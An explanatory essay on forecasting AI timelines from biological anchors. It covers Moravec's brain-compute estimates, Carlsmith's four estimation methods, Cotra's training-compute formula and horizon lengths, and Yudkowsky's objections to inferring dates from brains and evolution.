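# Inferring AI timelines from brains and evolution: when the biological analogy holds

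## How a forecast gets from biology to a date

Forecasts of AI timelines estimate when machines will match human abilities across most kinds of work. Some start from a quantity in nature, called a biological anchor, such as the computation a human brain performs each second or the computation all animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. The forecaster estimates from this anchor how much computing an engineered system will need for comparable abilities, then uses trends in the cost of computing to convert that requirement into a year.

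The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early forecasts. In 1988 he projected human-level AI for about 2010, and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a far more elaborate forecast with a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. When she released it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many of its inputs "aren't pinned down well". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist who founded the forum LessWrong, rejected all such forecasts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a long invented dialogue between himself, Moravec and others. He holds that evolution making a brain and people making an artificial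 general intelligence (AGI) are too dissimilar for anyone to infer the resources the second needs from those the first used.

Philosophers who study analogy call the known case the source and the unknown case the target. Here the source is a brain, or the evolutionary process that produced it, and the target is an AI system that nobody has built yet. Everyone in the dispute agrees that the two differ, but they disagree about whether the differences refute the inference or only weaken it. Understanding what is at stake requires a few units and a little arithmetic.

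### Units of compute

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on decimal numbers. FLOP measure an amount of computation, as litres measure an amount of water, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) is a rate, like litres per minute. A brain that ran at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, would perform 10^24 FLOP. Moravec's later figures use an older unit of rate, MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

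The quantities are so large and uncertain that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^27 is three orders of magnitude larger than 10^24.

The difference between a rate and a total matters because an AI model needs computation both to run and to be trained. Forecasters give running compute as a rate, the computation the finished model uses per second, and training compute as a total, all the computation used to produce the model. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a summary of Cotra's method for lay readers, describes training as trial and error on a huge scale: a model guesses the words in a recording, receives the right answer, adjusts its internal wiring, and repeats this millions of times. All those repetitions take far more computation than a single use. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a blog review of the dispute,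 points to a Japanese supercomputer that performs 10^17 FLOP/s, more than the 10^16 FLOP/s that Cotra allows for running a human-level system. But if producing such a system takes 10^30 FLOP, the same supercomputer would need 10^13 seconds, or roughly 300,000 years. Moravec compared the brain's rate with a computer's rate, so he left out the computation needed to produce the mind that the computer would run.

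Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed performance, due to better methods. The study on which Cotra mainly relied, by Hernandez and Brown, retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the newest matched the oldest with about 44 times fewer training operations. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's forecast, gives recent figures from the research group Epoch AI. Each year, developers have had about 3.6 times as much physical compute, and better methods have made each operation about three times as effective, so effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year.

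### From a biological quantity to a year

Call the biological quantity B and the compute that the engineered system needs C. The transfer gap, d, is the difference between them in orders of magnitude:

log10(C) = log10(B) + d

If d is 0, the engineered system needs exactly what biology used. If d is 2 it needs a hundred times more, and if d is −2 a hundredth as much. The forecast date is the year in which the effective compute that some project can afford reaches C. With E for the effective compute affordable today and g for the factor by which it grows each year,

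years to wait = (log10(C) − log10(E)) / log10(g)

B and C have to be in the same unit. When B is a brain's rate, adding d gives the rate at which the AI must run. A training total requires another rule, which relates a model's size to the computation needed to train it. Cotra bases that rule largely on the behaviour of existing machine-learning models, so this part of her forecast depends little on biology.

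The gap d also changes over time, because the compute an AI needs depends on how well its builders understand what they are doing. Cotra fixes the requirement at 2020 methods and counts later improvements as growth in effective compute. Yudkowsky thinks this dependence on understanding is exactly the problem. He makes the timing of AGI depend on the computing power available, the state of knowledge about cognition and algorithms, and a function that gives the computing power required at each state of knowledge. Only the available computing power can be graphed cleanly. He writes that "we know almost nothing" about the function, and not knowing any one of the three factors is enough to make the date unreliable.

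The arithmetic depends on the premise that compute is what AI developers lack. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held the opposite view. McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient for human-level AI but the theory was missing, and joked that it was short by two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, C was within reach decades ago, and we can't infer a date from when it becomes affordable. Moravec replied in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to Cotra's report gives some grounds for siding with Moravec: researchers had proposed many of the algorithms behind deep learning decades earlier, but these became competitive only when researchers got more compute. That is decent evidence that compute was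 a bottleneck for those methods, though it doesn't rule out other bottlenecks later.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a biological process used 10^26 FLOP to produce an ability, and that a forecaster sets d at 2. Then C is 10^28 FLOP. If the largest affordable project today can use 10^24 effective FLOP, effective compute must grow by four orders of magnitude. If it grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains about 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, so the wait is 4 / 0.56, or a little over seven years.

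Now let the forecaster be wrong about d by three orders of magnitude. If the true gap is 5, the wait is 12.6 years. If the true gap is −1, it is 1.8 years. Either way a thousandfold mistake about the requirement has moved the date by 5.4 years, because growth that compounds covers a factor of a thousand quickly. How quickly depends on the growth rate alone:

| Effective compute grows each year by a factor of | Orders of magnitude gained per year | Years to cover the four orders in the example | Years by which an error of three orders in d moves the date |
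|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.12 | 33 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 13 | 10 |
| 3.6 | 0.56 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| 10.7 | 1.03 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The slowest row follows from Cotra's assumption that the price of a given amount of computation halves every 2.5 years, if spending and methods stay the same. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec implies annual doubling when he replies that three orders of magnitude is "just 10 years of Moore's Law", the long-run tendency of computing power to double at regular intervals. The 3.6-fold rate is also about what Cotra's inputs implied for effective compute as a whole, according to Astral Codex Ten.

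The imaginary Moravec has a point, and it explains why these forecasters accept such rough biology, but it has two limits. First, an error in d shifts the date by a fixed number of years, whereas an error in the growth rate changes the whole wait proportionally, so it matters more the further away C is. Growing by ten orders of magnitude takes 18 years at 3.6-fold a year, but just under 10 at 10.7-fold. Second, growth may stop. Cotra assumes that the fall in hardware prices levels off after six orders of magnitude, and caps spending on a training run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. If total growth in the example is capped at six orders, a forecaster who sets d at 2 still gets a date in seven years, but one who sets d at 5 gets no date, because the requirement is seven orders away.

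### Measurement and analogy

Moravec wrote in 1998 that his estimates would ["depend on analogy and extrapolation"](). Extrapolation supplies E and g, and analogy supplies d.

A forecaster can plot hardware prices and spending on training and extend the lines, because chip makers publish specifications from which the cost of large training runs can be estimated. Choosing the trend still takes judgement. According to Astral Codex Ten, hardware prices had recently been halving every three to four years, but Cotra chose 2.5 years because she expected upcoming chips to restore the older pace. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because the result depends on the task chosen. Still, a mistake in any of these trends will show up in a few more years of data.

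No such data exist for d. B is uncertain too, by several orders of magnitude in the case of the brain, but there are brains to study. Measuring the transfer gap for general intelligence would require a finished machine that has it, and by then the forecast would be useless. Cotra makes a modest allowance for the gap. As Karnofsky explains, she assumes a model about ten times the size of a human brain, in case digital brains turn out less efficient than biological ones, which amounts to a d of 1 for running compute. Whether d is positive or negative is also debatable, because human designers might do better than the blind search of evolution, or worse, as they still do with many biological processes. Yudkowsky is confident that a sufficiently skilled builder could use less computation than the brain does, but he denies that this helps with dates, since nobody knows when builders will have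 the skill.

For narrower abilities, a biological system can be compared with a finished program that does the same job. Moravec compared the retina with robot vision programs that detect edges and motion, estimated that the retina's job takes 1,000 MIPS, and multiplied by 100,000 to account for the larger size of the whole brain. He could count the computing the programs used, but the multiplication assumes that the rest of the brain takes as much computing to imitate, for its size, as the retina does. That is a second analogy, added to the one between the retina and the programs.

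### Possibility, upper bound, central estimate

How much this matters depends on how the forecaster uses the biological fact. The least demanding use is to show that something can be done. Human brains are generally intelligent, so general intelligence is physically possible. Epoch AI describes Cotra as treating the brain as a "proof of concept" in this sense. Yudkowsky agrees, and gives it as a reason to expect AGI eventually. This use assumes only that the brain's success doesn't depend on something no machine could have. The conclusion is the same whether d is 2 or 20, which is also why it doesn't give a date.

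An upper bound requires a stronger claim, that d is no greater than some stated value. Vanessa Kosoy, in a comment that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, explains how that could hold. On her argument, engineers will match biology once they have as much compute if biology uses the best possible algorithm, and sooner if it uses a worse one. This assumes that engineers will find a near-best algorithm soon after they have the compute to run it. Kosoy herself was suspicious of one of the argument's supports, a smooth relation between compute and performance that persists across very different algorithms. An upper bound can still hold when engineering and evolution differ greatly, provided the differences mean that engineering needs fewer resources. A difference in the other direction, where nature had some resource that engineers lack, would threaten the bound.

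Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends Cotra's method as a source of soft bounds. He grants that developers will almost certainly not build transformative AI in the way her model represents, and that a lack of training data or suitable practice environments could delay them even if they had enough compute. But he claims that by 2060 they could afford training runs about as large as anyone can imagine needing, so he would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He puts the chance of its arrival at 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. These bounds are very soft, and 2060 is his median estimate however he reached it, because he gives even odds on either side.

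A central estimate is the hardest to justify, because the forecaster has to place the middle of the range for d, with the true value as likely to lie above it as below. This requires knowing how much a difference reduces the resources engineering needs, not just that it reduces them. Yudkowsky objects to Moravec's forecast on these grounds. He grants that the first AGI might need more or less hardware than a brain, but argues that nobody is entitled to call the two equally likely and put the median at the brain's level. Cotra's number has served in more than one of these roles. According to Astral Codex Ten, she regards the single giant training run as a useful upper bound, finds other considerations that push the opposite way, and settles on treating the result as a central estimate. An objection that rules it out as a central estimate may not rule it out as a bound.

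The dispute over dissimilarity is about which values d could take. If the differences between source and target refute the inference, d could lie almost anywhere, and learning B should not change anyone's estimate of C. If they only weaken it, the range for d is wide and perhaps centred on the wrong value, but B still makes some values of C more credible than others. At 3.6-fold annual growth, a range of six orders of magnitude in d spreads the date over about eleven years.

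## Estimates of the brain's computing power, from Moravec to Carlsmith

The brain's computing power has to be estimated indirectly. As Moravec recalled in 2004, in the early 1970s he compared the brain's switching operations with those of electronic circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second. For his book *Mind Children* (1988), he made a new estimate from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers had a fair idea of what it computes.

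### From the retina to the whole brain

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals whether the light in a small patch of the image differs across space or over time. In effect, the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. In the 1998 version of the argument, Moravec multiplies these three numbers to get 10^9 operations per second for the retina.

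Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up his estimate for the retina, and he did this in two ways. In *Mind Children* he scaled by the number of neurons, multiplied by 10,000 and arrived at 10^13. Ten years later he scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. That raised the multiplier to 100,000 and the estimate to 10^14. The tenfold increase came from the change in scaling method, not from any discovery about what the rest of the brain computes. Both estimates rest on an assumption Moravec states in *Ripples and Puddles*, that although most of the brain remains mysterious, its neurons seem to do about as much computation as those in the visual system.

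Anders Sandberg, who reviewed the paper alongside Hanson (1998), doubted this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. The retina is a flat, highly optimised structure that repeats a standard circuit, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could compute far more. Sandberg preferred to count signals, assuming 10^8 columns of about 100 cortical neurons each, 10^14 links between the columns and 100 spikes (electrical pulses) per second along each link. At one instruction per spike, this comes to 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

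Moravec defended scaling by volume. A large neuron may do the work of 50 small ones, so he expected evolution to maximise computation per unit of tissue, not per neuron. But he granted that the retina is atypical, and he could not tell whether this made his estimate too high or too low. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, evolution may have packed more computation into it than into average tissue, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate would be too low if evolution found better designs elsewhere in the brain, where the tissue need not be transparent.

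Moravec also checked his estimate of 10^14 instructions per second against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, which would take an ordinary computer about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate, so the figures agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec calls this efficiency plausible, but the check is close to worthless because he had no independent measurement of it. Someone who put it at a thousandth could use the same match to support an estimate of 3 × 10^15.

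### What failed in 2010

In *Mind Children*, Moravec projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach the 10^13 operations per second needed for human equivalence before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Yudkowsky opens *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* by presenting Moravec's forecast as strong AI in about 2010, and many people know it in that form. But Moravec headed the relevant section with human equivalence in 40 years, which points to 2028. His other writings give no sign that he expected AI in 2010 either. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he dated robots that reason to between 2030 and 2040, and in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. The hardware projection implies AI around 2010 only if we assume that AI arrives with the first machine fast enough to run it.

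That premise is still worth examining, because the hardware arrived on time. Moravec counted several supercomputers above 10^13 operations per second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech built one out of 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Cheap hardware was on schedule too. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) wrote that a single V100 graphics processor could perform about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost around $10,000. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had expected a tenth of that speed at the same price by 2020 or 2030. Yet neither the supercomputers of 2010 nor a single V100 in 2020 ran a program with anything like general human abilities.

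So the hardware trend held, and the estimate of the brain may have too, since 10^13 is still at the bottom of the range Carlsmith finds plausible. Moravec was wrong to infer that we would have a human-level mind once we had enough hardware to run one. His comparison left out training compute, which is a large omission. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times the roughly 10^10 FLOP it uses to classify one image.

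Moravec anticipated part of this in his 1998 paper, where he imagined factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, that would work through large training sets and copy the results into every robot sold. But he did not account for the computation needed for training when he estimated his dates. Such a factory computer, running at 10^17 operations per second, would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year, while most of Cotra's later estimates of the computation needed for training start at 10^30.

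Hanson had already asked Moravec whether progress in AI depends on the typical researcher's computer or the largest one in the field. If it depends on the typical one, Hanson argued, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied with a simple model in which AI arrives when an ordinary researcher's workstation reaches 10^14 operations per second. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got that much power. On this view, there was no reason to expect much from the supercomputers of 2010.

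Hanson's other objection, which was harder to answer, was that Moravec's evidence that AI keeps pace with hardware came from chess, vision and speech. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because computing power seemed to limit progress in them. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, and Moravec had little evidence that faster computers would help there. Moravec thought these researchers had made a giant mistake by trying to get intelligence from conscious thought alone, when most of it is unconscious and needs both computing power and accumulated knowledge. Hanson pointed out that this left open how fast anyone would accumulate the knowledge.

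### Copying a neuron and doing its job

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second is equivalent to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He says this is probably too few to simulate an actual neuron, which can emit 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He was estimating the computing power that efficient programs would need to reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together.

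Simulating a mechanism can take far more computation than doing its job. For example, a computer can add two numbers with a single instruction, but it would need millions of operations to get the same sum by simulating the changing voltages in a pocket calculator's transistors.

The estimate by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, is closer to the copying approach. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used both approaches. His lower bound, about 10^14, assumes programmers learn to imitate thousand-neuron groups as efficiently as Moravec's programs imitate the retina. His upper bound, about 10^17, assumes they have to simulate each neuron individually.

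Someone can copy neurons without knowing what they are for, as long as they know what the neurons are made of and how they connect. A program that does the same job directly needs less compute, but somebody has to discover it first. This is an example, small enough to study, of Yudkowsky's point that the compute needed depends on knowledge. The brain estimate depends on how much of the brain's work the programmers understand, so better neuroscience will not eventually narrow it to one number.

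### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task as well as the human brain does, given the right software. None of his methods measures the minimum, because the most efficient way to do these tasks might not resemble a brain at all. He notes that it is generally easier to show that a given amount of computing power is enough than to show that it is necessary.

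Carlsmith uses his **mechanistic method** to estimate how much computation it takes to model the brain's machinery in just enough detail to reproduce its abilities. Most of that computation goes to signals that pass between neurons through connections called synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. An average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, and modelling the effect of one spike at one synapse might take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying these gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Astral Codex Ten's short version uses 10^15 synapses, one spike a second and one FLOP per spike at each synapse, which gives 10^15 FLOP/s, the middle of that range on a log scale.

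The weak point is the phrase "just enough detail". If a neuron's chemistry matters for thinking, or if the branches that receive its inputs do complicated processing themselves, a few FLOP per spike will be too few. But much of what a neuron does may be upkeep or noise that a model can leave out. Carlsmith thinks the arguments for lower numbers are stronger. Several of the experts he consulted sympathised with the range, and others were more sceptical.

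The **functional method**, which Moravec used, starts with the computation an artificial system needs to approximate the function of one part of the brain, and scales that up to the whole brain. Carlsmith applies it to the retina and to the visual cortex, which processes input from the eyes, but trusts it less than the mechanistic method. He is unsure how much computation it would take to replicate either function fully, what the visual cortex is doing, and how far the retina resembles the rest of the brain. He takes the visual cortex figures as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 is not much too low. Some recent neural-network models of retinal neurons suggest higher numbers, and he gives those even less weight. I find it hard to see how the method could overcome these problems.

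The retina is the best understood piece of neural tissue, but estimates of the computing power needed to imitate it still depend heavily on the program used.

The **limit method** starts from the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle, which Carlsmith discussed with the physicist Jared Kaplan in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020). The principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A 20-watt brain can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP in an adequate model corresponds to at least one erased bit in the brain, then about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to run the model.

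The argument depends on this assumption. Landauer's principle limits bit erasures and does not directly limit FLOP, and a computer might need many FLOP to imitate a physical process that erases few bits. Carlsmith does not consider the method airtight, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the bound, partly because several experts were quite confident in arguments of this kind and partly because his other methods give lower numbers.

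The **communication method** uses the rate at which information moves around the brain to estimate how much the brain can compute. Computers also move data between their parts, so a forecaster could compare the two rates and infer the brain's computing power. Carlsmith explored the idea with Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* (2020), but Carlsmith had not vetted the estimates and included them mainly to prompt further work. The comparison assumes that brains and computers have a similar balance between moving information and processing it, which nobody has shown.

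Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and sees a less than 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He warns that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards low requirements. He also leaves out memory and the speed of moving data, which can matter more in practice than processing speed. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store its synapses, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

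Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate is of the computation a computer would need to model the brain, so much of the usual case against comparing brains with computers does not apply to it. He does not assume that the brain performs anything like FLOP, or that its architecture resembles a computer's. The brain's lack of a central clock, for instance, does not matter, because computers model plenty of things that don't resemble them. A dissimilarity weakens the estimate only if it increases the computation an adequate model needs. The range from 10^13 to 10^17 spans four orders of magnitude, which moves a forecast date by about seven years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year. Cotra took the middle of this range as the starting point for her own estimates.

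### What the modelling experiments found

Experiments can help answer whether a few FLOP per spike are enough. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London tested how large an artificial network has to be to reproduce the output of one neuron. They fed many patterns of synaptic input to a detailed computer simulation of a large pyramidal cell from the cortex, and trained networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. Only networks with five to eight layers predicted it well. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

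The successful networks had millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If a network uses each parameter about once per simulated millisecond, simulating one neuron takes several billion FLOP/s, and simulating 10^11 neurons takes between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP/s. That is thousands of times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, and people sometimes cite the experiment as evidence that estimates of the brain's computing power are far too low.

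A result published two years later undercuts that reading. In *The ELM Neuron*, Spieler and colleagues (2023) matched the same simulated cell with about 8,000 parameters, using a more compact model with a built-in slow memory. By the same rough arithmetic, the whole brain would need about 10^18 FLOP/s. The better-chosen model lowered the estimate by a factor of several hundred or more, so the first figure mostly reflected how poorly a standard deep network suited the task. Even 10^18 FLOP/s is an estimate of the computation needed to copy neurons, because both teams required their models to reproduce spikes to the millisecond. Nobody knows how much of that precision thinking requires.

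Work on the fruit fly suggests that very simple model neurons are enough for some jobs. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) used a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, to build a network of 64 cell types from the fly's motion-detecting pathways. They represented each neuron as a very simple unit. The connectome does not show how individual neurons and synapses behave, so they estimated those unknown values by training the whole network to detect motion in video. The activity of the trained units agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies of real flies.

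This is good evidence that simple units can be adequate once the wiring and the task are known. But it covers one well-studied function in an insect, and many neurons in the fly's visual system respond with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, so it doesn't settle how complex a model of a cortical neuron must be.

Larger simulations show how much computing power it can take to copy a brain without knowing what task its circuits perform. In 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated a mouse's entire cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Fugaku performs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than the top of Carlsmith's range for a human brain, though a human brain has some ten thousand times as many neurons as this model. The simulation reproduces electrical activity in realistic detail,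 but it does not see, learn or find food as a mouse does. It would therefore be a mistake to scale its computing power up to a human brain and treat the result as the amount human intelligence requires.

### Whether a machine could need less than a brain

The discussion so far concerns how much computing power would be enough. Yudkowsky is confident that a skilled builder could manage with less, based on three arguments in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.

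He begins with speed. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and neuroscientists' rule of thumb is that anything a brain does on the timescale of perception takes no more than 100 sequential steps. A chip can perform a billion sequential steps in a second. A fast serial machine can always imitate 1,000 parallel operations by doing them in turn, but a parallel machine cannot in general speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. Some tasks must therefore be very hard for a brain and easy for a chip. Moravec had made much the same point in his exchange with Hanson and the other reviewers, describing the brain as stuck with shallow masses of very slow components.

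The asymmetry is real, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky draws. It shows that some tasks take less computation in serial form, but not how much of general intelligence consists of such tasks. Recognising a face may be an inherently parallel task. The neural networks behind recent AI are also massively parallel, and their builders chose them partly because parallel chips run them quickly. A builder who knew how to exploit long chains of serial steps might do much better, but nobody knows how to do that yet.

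Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about precision. Exact components can easily imitate noisy ones, but noisy components need a lot of redundancy to produce an exact answer, so adding two 16-bit numbers would take more synapses than transistors. This matters for arithmetic, which people are bad at, but much less for tasks where a rough answer is enough. In those tasks, a digital chip may use many transistors for an exact multiplication when a synapse can do an approximate one.

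His third argument is that complicated biological systems are generally inefficient if they evolved recently. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes before they can fire again, and he estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. The biological "software" for general intelligence is much younger than neurons, so he expects it to be even further from optimal.

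In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), LessWrong writer Jacob Cannell disputes the physics. The Landauer minimum applies to slow, unreliable erasures, and a fast, reliable computer must use considerably more energy per bit. It also needs energy to send signals along wires. Taking both into account, Cannell concludes that the brain is close to the best that any conventional computer could achieve with the same energy. If he is right, the half-million-fold shortfall comes mostly from comparing the brain with a standard that no practical machine could meet.

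But even if Cannell or Yudkowsky were entirely right about thermodynamic efficiency, that would settle little about FLOP/s. Thermodynamic efficiency concerns the energy each operation uses, while the forecasts depend on how many operations a task takes. A brain could run an excellent algorithm or a poor one, whatever its energy efficiency. Cannell's argument therefore doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about software, which remains a plausible but unquantified guess based on how evolution usually works.

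The half-million figure is also circular, because estimating how efficiently the brain computes requires an assumption about how much it computes. At 20 watts, the Landauer limit allows 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, so a shortfall of half a million implies that the brain usefully performs about 10^16 operations a second, which is within Carlsmith's range. If the brain performed 10^20 operations a second, it would be only 70 times short of the limit.

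## From a brain to a training run: Cotra's 2020 estimates

Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is for running compute, and Astral Codex Ten notes that there is no obvious way to convert it into training compute. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI is transformative AI), based a conversion mostly on measurements of neural networks. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) cites a survey in which Cotra's draft was the second most common basis for people's views on AI timelines, after their own "inside view".

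### One estimate, step by step

Cotra's main estimates, which she calls the neural-network anchors, assume that developers train a network about as powerful as a brain with the methods of 2020. She calculates the cost as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's running compute. H is the horizon length, the amount of experience the model must process to get one useful training signal. P is the model's parameter count, and K × P^α is the number of training signals, or samples, it needs. Cotra measures experience in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the amount of processing a model running at human speed does in one second, so a model on fast hardware can get through a subjective year in hours.

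For F, she takes 10^15 FLOP/s from neuroscience and applies her tenfold allowance for less efficient engineering. The allowance is her judgement, based partly on comparisons between machines and their natural counterparts.

To get P, Cotra starts with the number of operations a network performs per parameter, which in typical architectures is between 1 and 100 FLOP for each input. She then guesses that a model working at human speed would process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. She bases this guess on human biology. A synapse passes on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, people read about four words a second, and fighter pilots react in about a tenth of a second. Her ranges for FLOP per parameter and inputs per second imply that a model running at 10^16 FLOP/s has between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Developers would prefer fewer parameters, because smaller models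 need less data, so she settles on about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

Cotra bases the number of samples entirely on evidence from machine learning about how much data existing models needed. She estimates that a model with P parameters needs 1,700 × P^0.8 samples. For 3 × 10^14 parameters, this is about 6.5 × 10^14 samples, or roughly two per parameter. GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had about 10^11 parameters, so she had to extend the trend by more than three orders of magnitude.

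That leaves the horizon length. Cotra's short range runs from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, with a median of 32. Using that median, the calculation is

10^16 × 32 × (6.5 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP

Cotra's own median for the short-horizon anchor is 10^31. She uses probability distributions instead of single values, which probably explains most of the difference. A twentyfold gap moves the date by a little over two years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year.

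| Step | Central value | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's running compute | 10^15 FLOP/s | Neuroscience |
| Allowance for engineered systems | × 10 | Judgement, with some comparisons between machines and organisms |
| Parameters | 3 × 10^14 | Measured properties of neural networks, plus human speeds |
| Training samples | 6.5 × 10^14 | Measured machine learning, extrapolated |
| Horizon length | 32 seconds, 9 hours or 1 year | Judgement, with a biological argument for the long end |

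The brain estimate matters more here than in a forecast of running compute alone. If a model needs ten times the running compute, Cotra also gives it ten times the parameters, so it needs about six times as many samples. Training compute therefore rises about 63-fold. Carlsmith's mechanistic range of four orders of magnitude becomes about seven orders of magnitude in training compute, which spreads the date over 13 years instead of seven years.

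But the total is so large mainly because neural networks in 2020 needed far more experience than people do to become competent. With a 32-second horizon, 6.5 × 10^14 samples contain about 2 × 10^16 subjective seconds of experience. A person reaches the age of 32 in about 10^9 seconds, so the model gets 20 million times as much experience as a 32-year-old has had. If developers found a much more efficient way to train neural networks, the total would be far smaller, even if the brain estimate were exactly right.

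### How much experience one training signal takes

Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and considers anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, so its horizon is very short. Cotra thinks a horizon this short could be enough for a lot of useful work. A model that answers customer service calls, for example, mostly has to learn to write sensible English and respond to what the customer just said, and it can learn both without waiting for the end of the call. At the other extreme, a model might spend several subjective years writing a novel before getting any feedback on its quality.

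Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from the fact that people learn much faster than neural networks. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, needed 400,000 subjective years. Cotra thinks a transformative model would have to pick up unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does, and she doubts that researchers will design a learning method that good by hand. They would have to train a model to be good at learning, which is called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have selected animals for learning ability in a similar way, over generations of months or years. If it takes about a generation to tell which of two animals learns better, a training run that selects for learning ability might also need horizons of months or years.

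This is a much looser analogy than the one between a brain and a network of similar size. Generation times show how long it took for natural selection to act on whether an animal survived and reproduced. A developer can test a learner on a hundred short problems without waiting for it to grow up. Cotra grants much of this and lists ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward behaviour that they expect to help later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. They can also split long chains of reasoning into short steps that a model learns separately. And a skill may carry over from short problems to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about 20, because its excellent fast-paced combat made up for mediocre strategy.

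She also considers what happens if a model needs a mixture of horizons. In one version, a fraction q of the training samples goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills with a ten-second horizon, and so on up to 32 years. If q is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years. These averages differ by more than five orders of magnitude, which moves the estimated date by about nine years, and nobody knew how to measure q.

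According to Karnofsky, the reviewers of Cotra's report found this its most contentious part. Some thought the most important tasks, and perhaps all of them, would have short horizons. Karnofsky agreed that she had erred on the side of caution here. The objection is strong because the case for horizons of months or years relies heavily on how evolution happened to work.

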